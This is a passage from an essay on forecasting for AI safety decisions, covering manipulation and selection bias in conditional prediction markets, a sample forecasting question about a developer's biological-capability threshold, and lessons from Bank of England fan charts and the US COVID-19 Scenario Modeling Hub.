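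Even when bets on the action not taken are cancelled, traders can profit by misreporting their beliefs to steer the decision. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that invests in either solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher market forecast of being profitable. The forecast is two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only one-third. If the trader reported this honestly, the company would choose wind, and the trader would earn nothing because they hadn't changed the wind forecast. If the trader instead corrects the solar forecast and falsely reports that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the trader believes is the worse investment, and the trader expects a profit of 2/9 under the market's scoring rule.

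Confounding is a separate objection because it applies even if nobody lies. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* illustrates it with an imaginary futarchy that makes the wrong choice in the 2016 US presidential election. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional markets share "all the same problems as observational studies" unless their designers are careful. A later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, says that the chance of A when you observe B may be no guide to the chance of A if you do B.

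Hanson accepts that the bias exists but thinks it is manageable, as the title of his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, suggests. He had already listed "decision selection bias" as a potential problem in his slides *Conditional Markets*. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he explains it using the example of a market that forecasts a company's share price if it keeps or fires its chief executive. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, which treats the flaw as fatal, discusses two of his answers, letting the market make the decision or letting the decision-makers trade.

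If the decision follows the market price automatically, a manager's private test results can't influence it. This removes the confounding in the example above, but it also means the developer must ignore the results unless traders have seen them. Some bias may also remain, because a bet on training counts only if the final prices favour training, which is more likely when other traders have learned something reassuring. A trader who allows for this will estimate a lower risk than if training were going ahead whatever the other traders knew.

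Letting the developer's managers trade would bring their private information into the prices, but it would also let them bet on a decision they control. The developer could bring much the same information into the prices by publishing the test results before trading ends, unless the results are dangerous to publish.

Hanson also suggests using prices conditional on the decision being made at random. The developer could let a coin decide in 2 per cent of cases and cancel all bets in the rest. Test results don't affect the coin, so the prices would approach the correct average effects, 35 per cent for training and 17.5 per cent for delay. But the developer would have to take the worse action about once in a hundred decisions. Cancelling 98 per cent of the bets would also give traders little reason to research the question unless the stakes were very large.

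For a decision about one frontier model, sharing the test results seems better than a lottery. The developer makes too few such decisions for a 2 per cent lottery to settle many bets, and an average over all models is less useful than a forecast for that one model.

### A model question

The following question asks whether an imaginary developer's next model will cross a biological threshold before its safeguards are ready.

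> On 1 March 2027, the developer will choose a plan for its next frontier model. Under Plan A, it starts pretraining between 1 and 15 March 2027. Under Plan B, it starts between 1 and 15 September 2027 and trains no model before then using more computing power than its largest existing model used. Under both plans, at least 60 staff work on safeguards from 1 March until the model's first external release. Suppose an outside authority assigned the plan. Under each plan, what is the probability that, within 12 months of the start of pretraining, the model will meet the developer's next biological threshold before the safeguards required at that threshold have passed the judge's test? The developer's policy as worded on 1 January 2027 defines the threshold and the safeguards, regardless of later revisions. If the developer abandons the model after starting pretraining, the judge decides from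 the versions that exist.

The sentence about an outside authority is there so that forecasters estimate the effect of the plan and don't treat a delay as a sign of bad news. The forecasts for both plans cover the 12 months from the start of pretraining. A shared deadline of March 2028 would give the model about a year to cross under Plan A but only six months under Plan B, so Plan B could look safer just because the model was observed for less time.

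| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The developer gives the forecasters all its relevant test results, and the judge publishes the test procedure |
| 15 February 2027 | The forecasters publish both probabilities and their reasons |
| 1 March 2027 | The developer announces its plan |
| 15 June 2028 | Deadline for the judge's verdict under Plan A |
| 15 December 2028 | Deadline for the judge's verdict under Plan B |

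If important new results arrive after 1 February, the developer shares them and postpones the decision until the forecasters have updated both probabilities. Otherwise, the choice of plan could again depend on information that the forecasts leave out.

One outside team makes both forecasts, and its members own no shares in the developer or its rivals. The developer announces in advance that it will choose Plan B if the forecasts show that this lowers the risk by at least 5 percentage points. The team's penalty uses the earlier formula, with c = 0.05 for Plan B, c = 0 for Plan A and w = 0.1:

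Penalty = y + c + 0.1(p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the judge finds that the model crossed before the safeguards passed, and p is the team's probability for the chosen plan. The team receives $100,000 minus $50,000 times the penalty. The developer sets aside the money for this payment before the forecasts are due.

Suppose the team reports 35 per cent for Plan A and 12 per cent for Plan B. The difference is 23 points, so the developer delays. If the judge finds no unprotected crossing, the penalty is about 0.051 and the team earns $97,428. If the judge finds one, the penalty is about 1.127 and the team earns $43,628.

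The team therefore has almost $54,000 at stake in the verdict, so the judge's independence is essential. Misreporting the risk of the chosen plan by 10 points costs the team only $50 on average. If the misreport also made a favourable verdict even 0.1 percentage points more likely, the team would profit from it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) argues that an adviser's report may influence the decision but must not influence the "answer key" used to pay that adviser. It shows that higher pay can overcome an adviser's limited interest in the decision, but can't stop the adviser from manipulating a judge they can influence, because it raises the rewards for both honesty and manipulation. This is why the judge publishes the test procedure before seeing any forecast and has no contact with the team until after the verdict.

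If the developer follows neither plan, the organizers cancel the question and pay the team a flat $75,000. The judge publicly explains what the developer did instead, so nobody can quietly remove an embarrassing forecast from the record.

The organizers don't score the forecast for the plan the developer rejects. They keep it on the public record, marked as untested, and leave it out of the team's accuracy statistics. If the developer delays and nothing goes wrong, that doesn't show whether Plan A would have been dangerous. The team had a reason to get the comparison right, because a misleading forecast for either plan could lead the developer to choose the costlier one. But if the team had reported 95 per cent for Plan A instead of 35, the developer would still have delayed and the team's pay would have been the same. Readers can therefore give some weight to the team's judgment that delay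 was worth its cost, but much less to the exact figure for Plan A.

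## What have central banks and epidemiologists learned from forecasts that change policy?

Central banks have spent decades forecasting inflation, which they partly control by setting interest rates. Similarly, a developer might forecast when a model will cross a safety threshold and then delay the crossing. Epidemiologists don't make policy, but governments and the public respond to their projections, and the response changes how many people die. Both fields have had to work out how to publish forecasts that can change the outcome, and how to grade them afterwards.

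### Forecasts that assume an interest rate

Interest rates take a long time to affect prices, so a central bank has to act on a forecast. Suppose a bank has an inflation target of 2 per cent, and inflation in two years will be 3 per cent if it keeps its interest rate at 4 per cent, or 2 per cent if it raises the rate to 5 per cent. The bank publishes the 3 per cent forecast and raises the rate, and inflation turns out to be 2 per cent. The forecast looks one percentage point too high, although it was correct for the interest rate it assumed and led to a good decision. Someone who always predicted 2 per cent, assuming the bank would meet its target, would have a better record but wouldn't help the bank choose the rate.

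The Bank of England's main forecast is conditional on assumed future paths for energy prices, government policy, the exchange rate and the Bank's own interest rate. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, describes these assumptions in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), his review of the Bank's methods after UK inflation passed 11 per cent in 2022.

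The Bank's forecasts assume that its own interest rate will follow the path implied by financial markets. This means the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee don't have to announce what they expect to do, but they may disagree with the markets. A surprise decision also moves market rates, so the assumption can be out of date on the day the forecast appears. In November 2022 the Bank projected a long recession, largely because markets implied higher rates than the committee probably expected to set.

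Investors learned that if the forecast showed inflation above 2 per cent in two or three years, the committee probably thought the market path for interest rates was too low. Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, calls this "a convoluted fixed-point problem" in the speech *Central reservations*. The committee knew how investors would read the forecast, and at times adjusted it to send the right signal.

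Taylor thinks this helped to bias the forecasts made between February 2025 and February 2026. Market prices implied high interest rates, which should have pulled forecast inflation below target. To bring it back to about 2 per cent, the forecast in effect assumed extra demand. That demand never came, and inflation turned out lower than forecast. A developer that publishes a crossing date conditional on its own training schedule would be similarly tempted to forecast a later date, because that makes the schedule look more responsible.

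The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand publish their own forecasts of the interest rate and base their economic forecasts on them. Their staff told Bernanke that market participants treat the interest rate forecasts as forecasts, not promises, and sometimes disagree with them. Bernanke left this option for the Bank of England to consider later, but Taylor favours a version of it. A developer could do the equivalent by publishing its planned training dates beside its forecast.

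### Fan charts and the Bernanke review

In the 1990s the Bank of England began publishing fan charts, which surround the central forecast with bands that widen further into the future. Each band shows the probability that a variable such as inflation will fall within a given range. By the time of Bernanke's review, staff based the width of the fan on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on those from 2020. The committee could then widen or narrow the fan, or skew it if members thought high inflation was a bigger risk than low inflation.

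Analysts check the calibration of a fan chart by counting how often the outcome falls inside each band. Ten years of quarterly forecasts give 40 outcomes. If these were independent, a perfectly calibrated 90 per cent band would contain 36 of them on average, and at least 32 about 98 per cent of the time. A band that contained only 25 would clearly be too narrow. In practice the outcomes are linked, because a single shock can throw off several forecasts in a row, so the test is weaker than it would be with 40 independent outcomes.

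*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) tested the Bank of England's charts against statistical models that estimate the percentiles directly. The charts were fairly well calibrated for inflation and less so for economic growth. The statistical models did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. A developer that aims to have safeguards ready by the 10th percentile most needs that part of the distribution.

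Bernanke recommended abolishing the charts. He thought past errors were a reasonable starting point, but found that the committee's adjustments had little or no explicit basis in data and gave a false sense of precision. The charts for different variables were also drawn separately, although a change in the risks to inflation should also change the risks to unemployment. Most of the journalists and investors he interviewed thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty.

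In their place, he wanted the Bank to publish its record of errors, describe the main risks in words and use scenarios regularly. Some scenarios would compare interest rate decisions, and others would show what happens if energy prices jump or the committee is wrong about how the economy works. He also wanted less emphasis on the central forecast, since a forecast based on one interest rate path can't show why that path is better than another.

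MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* reported that the Bank of England would accept all twelve of the review's recommendations. Eighteen months later, in October 2025, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank would keep its fan charts "for now" but base them only on past forecast errors. The committee would describe the balance of risks in words instead of skewing the charts. This seems a sensible compromise because it keeps the part of the chart that rests on evidence.

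In 2026, war in the Middle East made energy prices very hard to predict. The Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios and no central forecast, only the second time in recent memory that the Bank had not published one. The July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again included a central projection, along with two scenarios and simulations of different interest rate policies.

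Taylor objects to relying on scenarios because they don't come with probabilities. The uncertainty remains when the Bank stops charting it, or as he puts it, "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, has pointed out that readers who see three scenarios may also assume the middle one is the most likely. Taylor suggests publishing some guidance on how likely each scenario is. Developers would need similar guidance to choose a readiness date.

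### Grading a forecast whose assumptions failed

Bernanke also asked the Bank's staff to explain their large errors, and they published their first *Forecast Evaluation Report* in January 2026. The Bank's forecasts from mid-2021 had missed the 2022 inflation peak of 11.1 per cent by more than 8 percentage points. Staff reran their models with actual energy prices and found that energy explained about half of the error. Other global factors explained most of the rest. The error would have been larger if the Bank had not raised its rate further than the forecast assumed.

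A weakness of this method is that the Bank uses its own models to judge how much of its forecast error to excuse. If the models exaggerate the effect of energy prices on inflation, the Bank will attribute too much of the error to them. Even with these models, staff couldn't fully explain why inflation stayed high after 2022, when their forecasts were repeatedly too low.

A comparison with other forecasters is more convincing, because everyone faced the same shocks. Staff compared the Bank's record with simple statistical models, a mechanical run of the Bank's main model and a survey of outside forecasters. None would have forecast better than the Bank over the past decade. But the Bank's unemployment forecasts had been too high since 2015, and chance is unlikely to explain such a long run of errors in one direction.

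### Forecasts and scenarios during the pandemic

US epidemiologists used separate projects for forecasts and scenarios. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began in April 2020, predicted cases, hospital admissions and deaths one to four weeks ahead. The Scenario Modeling Hub followed in December 2020 and looked 3 to 12 months ahead. Its teams projected what would happen under stated assumptions about new variants and people's behaviour, which they didn't try to predict.

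Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two possibilities for each of two uncertainties. For example, a round might combine high or low vaccine uptake with either a more transmissible variant or a less transmissible one. Four to nine teams ran every scenario through their own models, and the organizers combined the results.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, graded 14 rounds. A projection could miss because the scenario never happened or because the model was bad, and they wanted to measure the second kind of error separately. They did this in two steps:

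1. They dropped every week after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated came to account for more than half of US infections. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
2. For the remaining weeks, they compared each scenario's assumptions with later data on vaccination and variants, and kept the closest scenario. If the data couldn't separate two scenarios, they kept both and gave them equal weight.

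They then compared the combined projections with a naive baseline, which assumed the numbers would stay at their current level, and with a second baseline, the Forecast Hub's prediction from four weeks before each date. The scores in the table approximate the CRPS, and a ratio below 1 means the Scenario Modeling Hub did better.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the combined 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
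| Outcomes inside a typical single model's 95% interval | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Score relative to the naive baseline | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Score relative to the four-week forecast | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The single models were badly overconfident. Combining them helped a lot, but the intervals still missed about one outcome in five instead of the intended one in twenty. Howerton and colleagues call this coverage "near target levels", which is generous. The projections clearly beat the naive baseline but did worse than the four-week forecasts, which usually had much more recent data, even though choosing the scenarios afterwards gave the projections an advantage.

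The Hub's method of combining models would also suit forecasts of crossing dates. It averaged the probabilities the models gave each outcome, after removing the highest and lowest. A common alternative is to take the median of the models' values at each percentile. Suppose one forecaster expects a crossing between months 6 and 12 and another expects it between months 24 and 30, each spreading the probability evenly. Averaging their percentiles would put the crossing between months 15 and 21, when neither expects it, with a 10th percentile of 15.6 months. Averaging their probabilities keeps both possibilities and gives a 10th percentile of 7.2 months. The Hub's method scored better than the alternative on the pandemic data.

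The projections were weakest at predicting turning points. The median projection correctly showed whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. It identified only 24 per cent of the rises, which hospitals most need to know about.

Scenarios also went out of date. In half of the 14 rounds, a new dominant variant caused a major departure from the scenarios' assumptions. Unanticipated variants took over an average of 22 weeks into the projection. The Hub had to cancel one further round before publication because Omicron had arrived.

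### Why the death toll can't grade a warning

Suppose epidemiologists project 100,000 deaths if the government does nothing and 30,000 if it closes schools and restaurants. The government closes them, and 32,000 people die. The second projection was close, but nobody has tested the first. Even if doing nothing would have led to only 40,000 deaths, the toll with closures could still have been 32,000. The toll therefore can't show whether the warning was a false alarm, as a critic might say, or whether the closures saved 68,000 lives, as a minister might claim.

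Regions that took no action are an imperfect substitute because they may have been less crowded, or people there may have stayed home without being told to.

Sometimes analysts can't tell which projection to grade. Several of the Hub's early rounds had scenarios for measures such as distancing, but Howerton and colleagues couldn't say which of those scenarios had come closest to reality, because they found no data detailed enough to show how effective the measures were and how far people had complied.

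A forecast can also score badly and still be a useful warning. The Hub's projections for the Delta variant missed the timing and size of the wave and scored worse than those for any other period. Howerton and colleagues still consider them an important warning that infections were likely to surge again. A health department would have been right to make room in its hospitals because of that warning.

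A good score also doesn't show that a projection gave good advice about policy. Two of the Hub's later rounds informed the decision to recommend updated boosters to a wide range of ages from September 2022. That decision depended on the difference between the scenarios with more and less vaccination, but only one level of vaccination could occur. Howerton and colleagues didn't try to assess whether the Hub had estimated such differences correctly.

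### What carries over to AI thresholds

Forecasters predicting a crossing date should state what they assume about the developer's plans, and they should use the developer's real schedule. The Bank of England's experience shows the problem with using someone else's assumption when the decision-maker doesn't believe it. Forecasters should also describe the assumed actions precisely enough that someone can later check whether they happened. An assumption such as "the developer proceeds with caution" would be as hard to check as compliance with distancing was.

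Organizers should score only the forecasts for the scenario that occurred, and they should decide in advance what would invalidate every scenario. In the pandemic, this was a new dominant variant, and for AI it might be a law that blocks large training runs or a merger between two developers. Organizers who decide afterwards may pick whichever scenario's forecasts fit the results best. Howerton and colleagues avoided this by choosing the scenarios whose assumptions, rather than projections, best matched what happened. These scenarios scored best in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a projection with less realistic assumptions, or one they had excluded as out of date, did at least as well.

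Scoring forecasts without accounting for their policy assumptions is safest over short periods. In November 2026 the Bank raised its rate to 4 per cent and forecast in that month's *Monetary Policy Report* that inflation would reach about 5 per cent by the middle of 2027. Energy prices account for most of that rise, and the new rate has little time to affect it, so the forecast can be graded much like any other. How fast inflation falls afterwards depends partly on what the Bank does next. Similarly, a developer can do little to change how a finished model will perform on next month's tests, but a forecast for the next two years covers several decisions about what to train.

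The statistical methods carry over less well to AI thresholds, because they need many well-measured outcomes. The UK's statistics office publishes an inflation figure every month, independently of the Bank, and the Hub could compare its projections with weekly counts from every state. Even these data had faults, since statisticians revise growth figures for years and the main source of US case and death counts closed in March 2023. But a capability threshold may be crossed only once, on a date nobody can determine exactly, and the developer usually decides whether it has been crossed.

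With so few outcomes, overconfidence is hard to detect. If a forecaster's 90 per cent intervals really contain the crossing date only 60 per cent of the time, at least four out of five independent crossings would still fall inside them about a third of the time. The Bank can now set the width of its fan charts from two decades of errors instead of the committee's judgement, which was the part of the charts that Bernanke trusted least. The width of a fan chart for a crossing date has to come from judgement, because there are almost no past errors to use.
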